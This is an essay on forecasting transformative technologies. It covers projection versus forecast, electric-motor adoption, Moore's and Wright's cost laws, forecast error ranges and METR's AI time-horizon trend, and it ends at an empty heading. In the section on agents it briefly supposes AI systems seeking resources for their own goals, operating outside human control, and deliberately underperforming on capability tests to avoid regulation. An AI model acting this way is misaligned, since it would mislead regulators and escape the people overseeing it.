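# Forecasting long-run technology paths after a transformative technology arrives

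## Deciding what to forecast

Long-run technology forecasting means predicting, years or decades ahead, what a technology will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what that use will change. Governments rely on it when they plan power stations or training colleges, and firms when they make investments that take twenty years to pay back. The hardest case is a *transformative technology*, which is a technology or new kind of agent that changes the growth or organisation of a whole economy or society. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2016, counted artificial intelligence (AI) as transformative if it caused a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND, notes that forecasters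 often express this threshold as a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

Economists use a related idea, the *general-purpose technology*. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, describe it as a technology that many industries use as an input, that has a lot of room to improve, and whose improvement makes research more productive in those industries. Their examples are the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. The label is easy to apply too broadly. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, reviewed other economists' lists, which included lasers and flexible manufacturing as well as steam, and worried that history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. The label also has limited use for dating a transformation, because a technology can be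 general-purpose for decades before it transforms an economy.

A *driver* is a quantity or choice that causes the outcome to change, such as research spending, production volume or regulation. A *trend line* is a curve fitted to past values of one quantity and extended into the future. Forecasters usually assume that the environment will keep changing in the same way, according to the textbook chapter *What can be forecast?*. A trend line does not model the drivers, and it works for as long as they keep moving together as they did before. Most of the methods in this field address whether a trend line is good enough for a transformative technology or whether a forecaster has to model several drivers separately.

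### Forecast, projection and scenario

A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen. A *projection* is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold. A *scenario* is an internally consistent account of one way the future could go, with or without a probability attached.

Population statistics show why the first two differ. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistics agency, publishes national population projections and warns readers that they are not forecasts. Its 2024-based edition assumes that migration adds a net 230,000 people a year in the long run, down from 340,000 in the 2022-based edition. The ONS had changed an assumption, not corrected an error in its arithmetic. If it lasted 25 years, that difference would remove 2.75 million migrants from the projected total, not counting the children they would have had. The ONS also runs the same method with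 a low migration assumption of 105,000 a year and a high one of 455,000, so readers can see how much the result depends on this assumption.

The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, calls the distinction between projections and forecasts one "without difference", but it starts its case from the origins of the two words, which prove little. A stronger objection is that an agency that labels one variant "principal" can expect planners to treat it as the likely outcome, whatever the warning beside it. The IPCC Data Distribution Centre's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the UN's climate science panel, has a workable rule that a projection becomes a forecast once someone brands it "most likely". The projection's author should then expect others to score it as a forecast.

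Writers use "scenario" even more loosely. In its chapter on climate impacts, the IPCC (2007) reserves the word for alternative images of the future without assigned likelihoods, but in its chapter on scenarios for cutting emissions, it notes that some studies call a best-guess forecast a scenario. Anyone comparing published work therefore has to check what each author meant. A goal states what somebody would like to happen, and OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of an online textbook, warns that businesses frequently confuse goals with forecasts. A company's target date for a product is a goal until someone shows how the company will meet it.

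### Why the outcome comes first

A forecaster has to decide what to forecast before choosing a method. OTexts' *Determining what to forecast* gives the example of a factory, where forecasting every product line is a different task from forecasting groups of products, and forecasting weekly data is different from forecasting annual data. This choice matters much more with a transformative technology. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047. The median for "full automation of labor", which sounds like a similar outcome, was 2116, 69 years later.

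Sarma and colleagues, who report these figures, explain the gap in two ways. In one passage they say full automation comes later because it takes economic deployment as well as capability. In another they attribute the same 69 years to a framing effect, meaning that the wording of the question changed the answer. If the first explanation is right, respondents expect a long wait between machines being able to do the work and actually doing it. If the gap is a framing effect, much of it is noise in how people answer, and neither date deserves much weight. Either way, a forecast of "AI by 2047" can't be interpreted without the sentence the respondents were asked to judge.

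Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by separating three stages, as Sarma and colleagues do. The first is the *existence of a capability*, when at least one system can do the task, probably inside the company that built it. The second is *operational deployment*, when widely used products or workflows include the capability. The third is the *onset of societal transformation*, when the capability measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability and economists mostly forecast transformation, so an expert who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level) by 2030 and another who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

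The electric motor is the best-documented case of how long the gaps between capability, deployment and productivity gains can be. According to Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, a factory probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, and the engineer Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable and efficient direct-current motors of more than one horsepower in 1885. The capability therefore existed by 1885. Deployment and productivity then changed as follows.

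| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery, US factories | Output per hour worked, US manufacturing (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 126.8 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146.2 |
| 1909 | 25% | 166.5 |
| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 |
| 1929 | 78% | 321.5 |

Electricity first drove half of factory capacity in about 1919, some 34 years after Sprague's motor. Productivity jumped in the decade after that. David (1990) remarks that an observer around 1900 might well have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

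The two right-hand columns show that growth in output per hour did not track the spread of motors. Between 1909 and 1919, motors' share of capacity rose by 28 percentage points and output per hour rose by 12 percent. Between 1919 and 1929, their share rose by slightly less, 25 points, but output per hour rose by 72 percent. Even a perfect forecast of the motor's spread would not have predicted this faster growth in output per hour.

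The reason lies in how factory owners used the motors. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes how a steam engine turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to machines standing in rows parallel to it. Owners at first replaced only the engine, keeping the shaft and the rows. Later they gave each group of machines its own short shaft and motor, and finally they put a motor on every machine. They could remove the shafts, build lighter single-storey plants and arrange machines in the order of the work only after this last step. David and Wright add that owners were slow to scrap old plants that still ran, and that the real price of electricity from utilities fell substantially only after 1914–17. Labour had also become more expensive with the end of mass immigration from Europe. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to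 general prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright describe the 1920s as a time when separate changes came together, so a forecast that follows only one of them would fit that history poorly.

This is one technology in one country, and there are reasons to expect AI to move faster. Cloud software reaches users almost at once, and Sarma and colleagues note that 100 million people used ChatGPT within two months of its launch. They also warn against assuming that historical gaps will hold. But the number of users measures only the shallowest form of deployment, like the number of factories that had attached a motor to the old shaft. It is little help in predicting when organizations will restructure their work around AI.

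The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures for UK policymakers, keeps the stages separate for similar reasons. Its team used to treat job losses as part of AI adoption. The 2026 edition makes labour displacement a separate *critical uncertainty*, a driver with a large effect on the outcome and an unknown future value, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs. Two of the scenarios have the same slowdown in AI progress, but one has limited adoption, little economic gain and job losses confined to certain sectors, while the other has significant adoption and considerable job losses.

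### When the technology is an agent

Sprague and his competitors designed better electric motors, and a forecaster could estimate the supply of such engineers, a driver of progress, separately from the number of motors sold. But a technology that is a new kind of agent, able to pursue goals and choose its own means, can supply the labour that improves it. OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself" (quoted by Sarma and colleagues). This is a company's description of its own product, and the phrase covers anything from help with debugging to running the research. If the contribution grows, research effort becomes partly a product of the technology being forecast, and a curve fitted to earlier years cannot capture that feedback loop.

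Agents may also compete for resources. A steam engine burns the coal its owner buys, so its spread depends on what owners find worth paying for. An agent with its own goals could seek electricity, computing power or money to pursue them, and human demand would then no longer limit its spread. The Government Office for Science lists AI systems operating outside human control among the risks for 2030, and in its fastest scenario, systems whose aims differ from what people intended pose severe risks. How likely this is remains an open question. A forecast of an agent's spread depends on an assumption about who controls the agent, and the forecaster should state that assumption.

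People have always reacted to forecasts of technology, by investing early or by passing laws. Sarma and colleagues observe that tying rules to the amount of computing used to train a system gives developers an incentive to game the threshold. An AI agent can also read a forecast and react to it. Suppose a government announces that it will tighten its rules once AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks. A system that knew of the plan and preferred to avoid the rules would have a reason to do badly on tests of that ability. A system might instead help speed up its own deployment, which Sarma and colleagues mention as one way the old gaps between stages could shrink.

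### How far ahead

A small error in a forecast growth rate matters more over a longer horizon. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 3 percent a year and the other by 4 percent, the second will be about 10 percent larger after 10 years and about 2.6 times as large after 100.

| Years ahead | At 3% a year | At 4% a year | Second economy larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 116 | 122 | 5% |
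| 25 | 209 | 267 | 27% |
| 100 | 1,922 | 5,050 | 163% |

If two economies start at the same size and one grows 3 percent a year while the other grows 4 percent, the ratio of their sizes after *t* years is $(1.04/1.03)^t$, which doubles about every 72 years. Someone who doesn't know which rate to expect can still draw up a five-year budget, but can't say whether the economy will grow 19-fold or 50-fold over a century.

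This case is easy because both rates are constant, whereas a transformative technology may change the rate. David and Wright estimate that trend growth in US manufacturing labour productivity rose from 1.5 percent a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1 percent in 1919–29. That increase is more than three times the gap in the table.

A longer horizon also changes which drivers a forecaster can hold fixed. In 1899, a forecaster could take the existing factory buildings as given when looking five years ahead, but not thirty, because replacing those buildings was a large part of what changed by 1929.

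### A specification to fill in

Vague questions about technology usually don't specify a quantity, a unit, a place, a date, the condition assumed or the decision the answer will inform. For example, a UK education ministry might ask "Will AI take office jobs?" because it has to decide how much retraining to pay for.

| Item | What the forecaster writes down |
|---|---|
| Quantity | People employed in administrative and secretarial occupations |
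| Unit | Thousands of people, annual average, from the official labour force survey |
| Place | United Kingdom |
| Date | Calendar year 2035 |
| Condition assumed | No new UK policy on AI or on retraining; people still decide where AI is used |
| Decision served | How many adult retraining places to fund from 2030 |

The quantity in the first row is a headcount, which an official survey can measure. "Jobs lost to AI" would be closer to the original question, but nobody observes it directly. If an office closes, people will argue for years over whether AI, a recession or a merger was the cause, but the ministry has to retrain the clerks in any case.

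Even a measurable quantity needs a precise definition. *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, Atack and Bateman's table for the *Historical Statistics of the United States*, lists the same motor horsepower for 1929 as Devine does, but splits it by where the electricity came from. Motors that ran on purchased electricity made up 53 percent of the table's total for factory power, while Devine's figure for all motors is 78 percent. A forecast made in 1900 that "electricity will supply three-quarters of factory power by 1929" would have been right if it counted all motors, but badly wrong if it counted only those running on purchased electricity.

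The condition deliberately excludes new policy. The ministry wants to learn what happens if it does nothing, so that it can judge whether acting is worth the money. The Government Office for Science excludes UK government intervention from its scenarios for the same reason. The ministry's result is a projection, and becomes a forecast only if the ministry also expects the condition to hold. A second run with a retraining programme in place would show the programme's effect.

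Different decisions need different forecasts, even when the AI systems are the same. An agency that protects hospital networks from AI-written attacks has little use for a forecast of employment in 2035. It needs to forecast a capability, such as how often the best available system succeeds in breaking into a defended test network. It also needs the forecast for a much nearer date, because a dangerous capability can do harm long before most offices have adopted AI.

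## Fitting a trend line and stating its error

After choosing a quantity to forecast, a forecaster has to decide how to measure it, which years of data to use and what shape of curve to fit, then estimate how far off the extended curve is likely to be. Published work gives limited guidance on these choices. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, screened 5,498 search results for studies that extend trends in technology data and kept 25. They note that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best, and that success depends on picking a suitable curve.

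The largest tests measure progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a technology, because cost is comparable across products as different as polyethylene and transistors. This works only if the unit stays the same. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give electricity as a good example, since a kilowatt-hour is always a kilowatt-hour. Televisions are a bad one, because they have improved so much that their price alone understates the progress. Even for electricity, a cost series counts spending on cleaner and safer power stations as a lack of progress.

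### Two laws of falling cost

*Moore's law* began as Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its generalised form, it is the rule that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

$$p_t = p_0\,e^{-\mu t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the cost after $t$ years and $\mu$ is the rate at which it falls. *Wright's law*, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for the cost of aircraft, is the rule that cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production:

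$$p_t = p_0\left(\frac{X_t}{X_0}\right)^{-w}$$

Here $X_t$ is the total number of units made worldwide up to year $t$. Each doubling of $X_t$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-w}$, so a 20 percent fall per doubling means $w$ is about 0.32.

Moore's law treats a technology's cost as depending only on time, while Wright's law treats it as depending on cumulative production, which people often interpret as learning by doing. A government that buys extra solar panels to make later panels cheaper is relying on Wright's law. If cost depended only on time, later panels would become just as cheap by the same date without the purchase.

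Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws and four rivals on 62 technologies, mostly in chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of annual data for each. For each technology, they fitted each law by least squares to the data up to a past year, forecast the later costs and compared them with the actual ones, a method called *hindcasting*. They scored each forecast by the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs, so a forecast three times too high counted as much as one three times too low.

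| Law | What cost depends on | Formula | Performance in the hindcasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production $X$ | $p = BX^{-w}$ | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | $p_t = BX_{t-1}^{-w}$ | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | $p = Be^{-\mu t}$ | Close to Wright, slightly worse far ahead |
| Goddard | Annual production $q$ | $p = Bq^{-s}$ | Worse a few years ahead |
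| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | $p = Bq^{-s}X^{-w}$ | Worse far ahead |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | $p = Be^{-\mu t}X^{-w}$ | Fitted the past well, forecast badly |

The two laws that combine drivers forecast poorly. Nordhaus's law fitted the known data well, but its errors on new data were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final ranking. This is *overfitting*, in which a formula with more adjustable numbers fits the random variation in past data along with the underlying pattern. The result suggests that adding a driver doesn't always improve a forecast, at least when there are only 10 to 39 data points and the two drivers have risen together.

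Wright's law was slightly more accurate than Moore's law, but it gives the cost at a stated level of cumulative production. Anyone using it for a real forecast has to forecast production first, and any error there carries over into the cost, whereas Moore's law needs only a date. Differences in error between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the laws.

### When production speeds up

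Moore's and Wright's laws performed so similarly because production in the database tended to grow exponentially. The economist Devendra Sahal had worked out the consequence in 1979. If cumulative production grows as $X_t = X_0 e^{gt}$, Wright's law becomes

$$p_t = p_0\,e^{-wgt}$$

which is Moore's law with $\mu = wg$. Nagy and colleagues checked this by calculating $\mu/g$ for each technology and comparing it with the value of $w$ that they had fitted directly. The two values lay close together. In data like these, a forecaster can't tell whether production or time is responsible.

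Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. Take a technology whose cost falls by 20 percent per doubling of cumulative production, and whose cumulative production grows at a logarithmic rate of 0.10 a year, or about 10.5 percent. Both laws then give a fall in cost of about 3.2 percent a year, which leaves the cost after 20 years at about 53 percent of its starting value. Suppose a new technology, such as cheap robot labour, raises the growth rate to 0.40. Moore's law still gives 53 percent after 20 years, while Wright's law gives about 8 percent.

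That 8 percent assumes that *cumulative* production starts growing at 0.40 immediately. More realistically, annual output would speed up first and the growth of the total would catch up later, because past production is fixed. At a growth rate of 0.10, a year's output is about a tenth of everything ever made. If annual output then grows at 0.40, cumulative production rises about 750-fold over 20 years, rather than about 3,000-fold, and Wright's law gives a cost of about 12 percent.

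| What happens to production | Cost after 20 years, Moore's law | Cost after 20 years, Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative production keeps growing at 0.10 | 53% | 53% |
| Cumulative production grows at 0.40 | 53% | 8% |
| Annual output grows at 0.40 | 53% | 12% |
| Annual output stops growing | 53% | 70% |

A growth rate of 0.40 sustained for 20 years would be extraordinary. Production would double every 21 months, while Nagy and colleagues put the doubling time for solar panel production, a fast-growing industry, at roughly three years. But a forecaster who expects a transformative technology already expects something extraordinary, and in that case the choice between Moore's law and Wright's law starts to matter. After only five years of faster output, Moore's law gives 85 percent of the starting cost and Wright's law gives 74 percent.

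The historical evidence can't settle which law to use in this case because, as Nagy and colleagues acknowledge, their database has too few technologies whose production did not grow exponentially. Falling prices also make people buy more, which raises production. If this effect explains most of the historical correlation between production and cost, forcing production up will lower costs by less than Wright's law implies. It is sensible to forecast with both laws and report the gap between them as part of the uncertainty.

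### How large the error should be

A cost forecast without an error range is hard to use. Farmer and Lafond worked out what that range should be from a simple model. They treat the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a *random walk with drift*, meaning that each year's value is last year's value plus a steady trend and a random shock:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} - \mu + n_t$$

The shocks $n_t$ have a standard deviation of $K$. In an ordinary regression, a shock affects only that year's cost, and the next year's cost is expected to be back on the line. In a random walk, a shock permanently shifts the series, so a forecast starts from the latest cost rather than the fitted line. Nagy and colleagues used regression lines. Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk forecasts better on average, especially for the next few years.

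The forecaster estimates $\mu$ as the average yearly fall over the last $m$ years, which depends only on the first and last costs in the window. The forecast for $h$ years ahead is then $y_t - \hat{\mu}h$, and it goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, which adds $K^2h$ to the variance of the error. The estimate of the trend is also slightly off, with a variance of $K^2/m$, and the forecast multiplies that mistake by $h$, which adds $K^2h^2/m$. Together they give

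$$\text{error variance} = K^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right)$$

The second term exceeds the first once the forecast horizon $h$ is longer than the record $m$, so error in the estimated slope then contributes more to the forecast error than future surprises do.

This formula treats $K$ as known. A forecaster who has to estimate it from the same $m$ years should multiply the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated $K^2$, by $(m-1)/(m-3)$. That is an increase of 12 percent when $m$ is 20. A larger correction comes from correlated noise. Costs that fall unusually fast one year tend to do so the next year as well, partly because many published figures are averages over a year. If a fraction $\theta$ of each shock carries over into the following year, the variance becomes

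$$\frac{K^2}{1+\theta^2}\left[-2\theta + \left(1 + \frac{2(m-1)\theta}{m} + \theta^2\right)\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right)\right]$$

With $\theta = 0$ this reduces to the simpler formula. Farmer and Lafond found that $\theta = 0.63$ matched the errors in their hindcasts.

The table below applies this to a technology with 20 years of data and yearly noise of 0.15, Farmer and Lafond's estimate for solar panels. A factor of 2.6 means the actual cost should fall between the forecast divided by 2.6 and the forecast multiplied by 2.6 about two-thirds of the time.

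| Years ahead | One standard deviation, independent shocks | One standard deviation, correlated shocks ($\theta = 0.63$) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.6 |
| 10 | factor of 1.8 | factor of 2.2 |
| 20 | factor of 2.6 | factor of 3.6 |
| 50 | factor of 7 | factor of 15 |

Correcting for the correlation changes the conclusions as well as the ranges. Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of data on solar panels, whose cost fell about 10 percent a year, and estimated a probability of about 5 percent that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Without the correction, the estimate would have been about 1 percent.

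Their evidence for the formula is good over periods of up to 20 years. They made 6,391 hindcasts on 53 technologies, each from only six years of data, and the errors grew much as the corrected formula predicts as the hindcasts reached further ahead. The uncorrected formula predicted squared errors about half as large as the actual ones. But there are some reasons to think even the corrected range is too narrow for a transformative technology.

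Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. This selection matters because someone forecasting a young technology doesn't yet know whether its cost will fall like the transistor's or rise like nuclear power's. Technologies that improve quickly also have noisier costs. Yearly noise was 0.38 for DRAM, a type of computer memory, and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. With yearly noise of 0.40, 20 years of data and correlated shocks, one standard deviation of error in a 20-year forecast is a factor of about 31. The 50-year row in the table extends the formula well past the forecast lengths at which anyone tested it.

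Farmer and Lafond also compared windows of different lengths. Their errors shrank as the window grew, up to 16 years, the longest window for which they had data on enough technologies. This is expected if each technology improves at a stable underlying rate, and it supports using all the available data. If the rate has changed, older data bias the estimate towards the old rate, and a shorter window may do better.

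### The window problem in METR's time horizon

Forecasters of AI face this choice with one of the field's most-cited trend lines. METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, measures an AI model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Its staff time skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, or estimate the time where nobody has done the task. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve for its chance of success:

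$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (T/H)^{\beta}}$$

$T$ is the time a person needs for the task, $H$ is the 50 percent time horizon, or the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. $H$ measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works on its own.

METR fits an exponential to these horizons over time. According to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this curve fitted the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects the S-shaped logistic curve because the data show no slowdown yet, and without one, small changes in the early data would greatly change the curve's estimated ceiling. This is a fair reason not to fit a logistic curve, but it isn't evidence that the growth has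 no ceiling.

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the window used to fit it. In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times based on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The next table extends each of these trends to the end of 2028, starting from 16 hours on May 8, 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart.

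| Data window | Doubling time | 50% time horizon at the end of 2028 | In working time, at 2,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | about 490 hours | 3 months |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | about 2,700 hours | 16 months |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | about 31,000 hours | nearly 16 years |

The longest projection is more than 60 times the shortest, although all three use the same measure and the same kind of curve. (The last row uses METR's unrounded doubling time of 88.6 days. Rounding it to 89 lowers the projection by about 1,000 hours.) The shortest describes a project that would take a person three months, and the longest one that would take sixteen years. Those projects need different plans, and we can't use goodness of fit to choose between the projections. The uncertainty is also large within a single window. METR's 95 percent interval for the doubling time since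 2023 runs from 107 days, which gives a projection of about 8,500 hours, to 161 days, which gives about 1,000.

The choice of tasks has a similar effect. On METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, and the projection for the end of 2028 would be about 7,600 hours. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two sets measure slightly different quantities. People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks that METR rated at eight hours or more, so the times for the other 26 are estimates.

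The starting point is also uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's estimate for Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", with a 95 percent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable on this set. All three projections therefore start from a lower bound. A better starting value would multiply them all by the same factor, so the ratios between them would stay the same.

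METR fitted these doubling times before it corrected a mistake in its method in March 2026. The original procedure penalised steep success curves, which made every curve a little too flat and raised the estimates for the strongest models. The correction lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models less (METR, 2026). A 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling, so it should lengthen the doubling times by only a few percent. Because growth compounds, adding just four days to the shortest doubling time reduces the projection from 31,000 hours to about 22,000.

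The same March analysis shows how fragile the highest estimates in the series had become. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, was 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on five public research-engineering tasks. METR also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the record was now strictly better, because the curve no longer had to stay shallow to account for a few failures on easy tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy Lee notes that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months could be a statistical artefact.

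METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Starting from 40 hours at Astra's release in September 2026, that pace gives about 8,600 hours at the end of 2028, between the two higher projections in the table. The trend has continued past the limit of the old task set, which weakens the case that the acceleration was only noise but doesn't show which pace will hold for the next two years.

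The choice of time window also complicates the result of a second METR study. METR spent August to October 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic. Since October 2025, the company's index of model capability had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary growth afterwards look like a speed-up.

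### A good fit to the wrong measure

A forecaster could choose the right window and still extend the wrong series. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the November update, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, and that the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

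Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR-style figures with data on AI's performance on real work inside AI companies. Naam finds that, at an 80 percent success rate, models could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates on METR's scale were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict.

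The size of that gap is uncertain. Naam calculated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index, because METR had not measured them directly. He also adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task. Naam says a specialist who knows the work could be up to ten times faster, which would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. The difference in *growth* is a more serious problem for a forecaster. A constant gap only delays the forecast by a fixed number of doublings, but a widening gap means the trend line is measuring something other than useful work.

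### Damped trends

A trend line doesn't have to keep its slope forever. In a *damped trend*, the forecaster keeps the latest estimate of growth but reduces it by a constant proportion in each later period. With a damping factor $\phi$ between 0 and 1, the forecast for $h$ periods ahead is

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = y_t + b\,(\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)$$

where $b$ is the latest change per period. If $\phi$ is 1, this is an ordinary trend line. If $\phi$ is 0.95, twenty periods of growth add up to only about 12 periods' worth, and the forecast eventually levels off at 19 periods' worth.

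Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie proposed damped trends in 1985 because straight trend lines tended to overshoot. Much of the evidence for damping comes from forecasting competitions, in which researchers run many methods on the same series and compare the results with data the organisers held back. In the M3 competition, which Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon reported in 2000, smoothing with a damped trend was more accurate on average over 3,003 series than the same method with an undamped trend. The M4 competition of 2018 gave the same result on 100,000 series.

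Those series were mostly business, economic and demographic data, and the annual forecasts went only six years ahead. For technology, Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts are weak evidence in the same direction. Beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall somewhat more slowly than the trend predicted, although few of their series were long enough to test this. But Nagy and colleagues cite work showing that improvement in information technology has sped up over long periods.

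Even mild damping has a large effect on a fast trend. If the growth rate behind METR's 89-day doubling time shrank by 5 percent every 89 days, the horizon at the end of 2028 would be about 4,600 hours instead of 31,000. METR's data don't support that factor, because the doubling time has been getting shorter, so a forecaster who wants to damp the trend needs a reason from outside the data. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, offers one by predicting a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. The reasoning is presumably that a company can multiply a small budget item many times over, but not one that is already large. Even if this is right, it gives a rough date for the slowdown but little indication of how sharp it would be.

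## Judging whether a new technology will break the trend

A damped trend assumes that progress will slow gradually, but some trends change abruptly. A *discontinuity* is a single jump in a measure, sized in years of progress at the earlier rate. A *structural break* is a lasting change in the process that generates a series, after which the old fit no longer applies. A change in the growth rate usually matters more to a long-run forecast than a jump. A jump worth 20 years of progress makes every later milestone arrive 20 years earlier. Doubling the growth rate adds one extra year of progress in the first year, but 50 extra years over the first 50 years.

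### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected historical jumps to learn how likely AI is to have one. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. (Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the number as 37 in one place and 38 in another.)

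To size a jump, the researchers work out how long the old trend would have taken to make the same progress, then subtract the time that actually passed. If a measure goes from $y_0$ to $y_1$ in $\Delta t$ years, the size in years is

$$D = \frac{y_1 - y_0}{r} - \Delta t \quad\text{or}\quad D = \frac{\ln(y_1/y_0)}{g} - \Delta t$$

for a trend that had been rising by $r$ units a year or at an exponential rate of $g$. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 five years ago, had been gaining 2 units a year and now reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers choose the shape and starting date of the old trend by judgement. They call a jump *large* if it exceeds 100 years, and *robust* if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new value to fall well outside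 it.

Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | Measure | Size in years of past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Same | 1,335 |
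| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

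Five more events produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years: the warship HMS Warrior in 1860, the Eiffel Tower in 1889, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft in 1956, metal pellets that a rocket shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper in 2009.

Another 48 events departed from the researchers' best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the trend was too short, sparse or noisy for this to mean much. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, counts as a 1,465-year jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic because it was much quicker than his first. AI Impacts attributes the difference to experience and chance rather than better ships.

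Measuring a jump in years of progress at the previous rate makes it look large in a slow trend and small in a fast one. A measure that doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace of METR's time horizon, would have to rise a billion-fold at once to count as a ten-year discontinuity. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in either of its AI measures, the ratings of chess programs and error rates in an image-recognition contest. This finding is weak reassurance for someone whose plans would fail if AI capability rose tenfold in a month.

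### What caused three of the jumps

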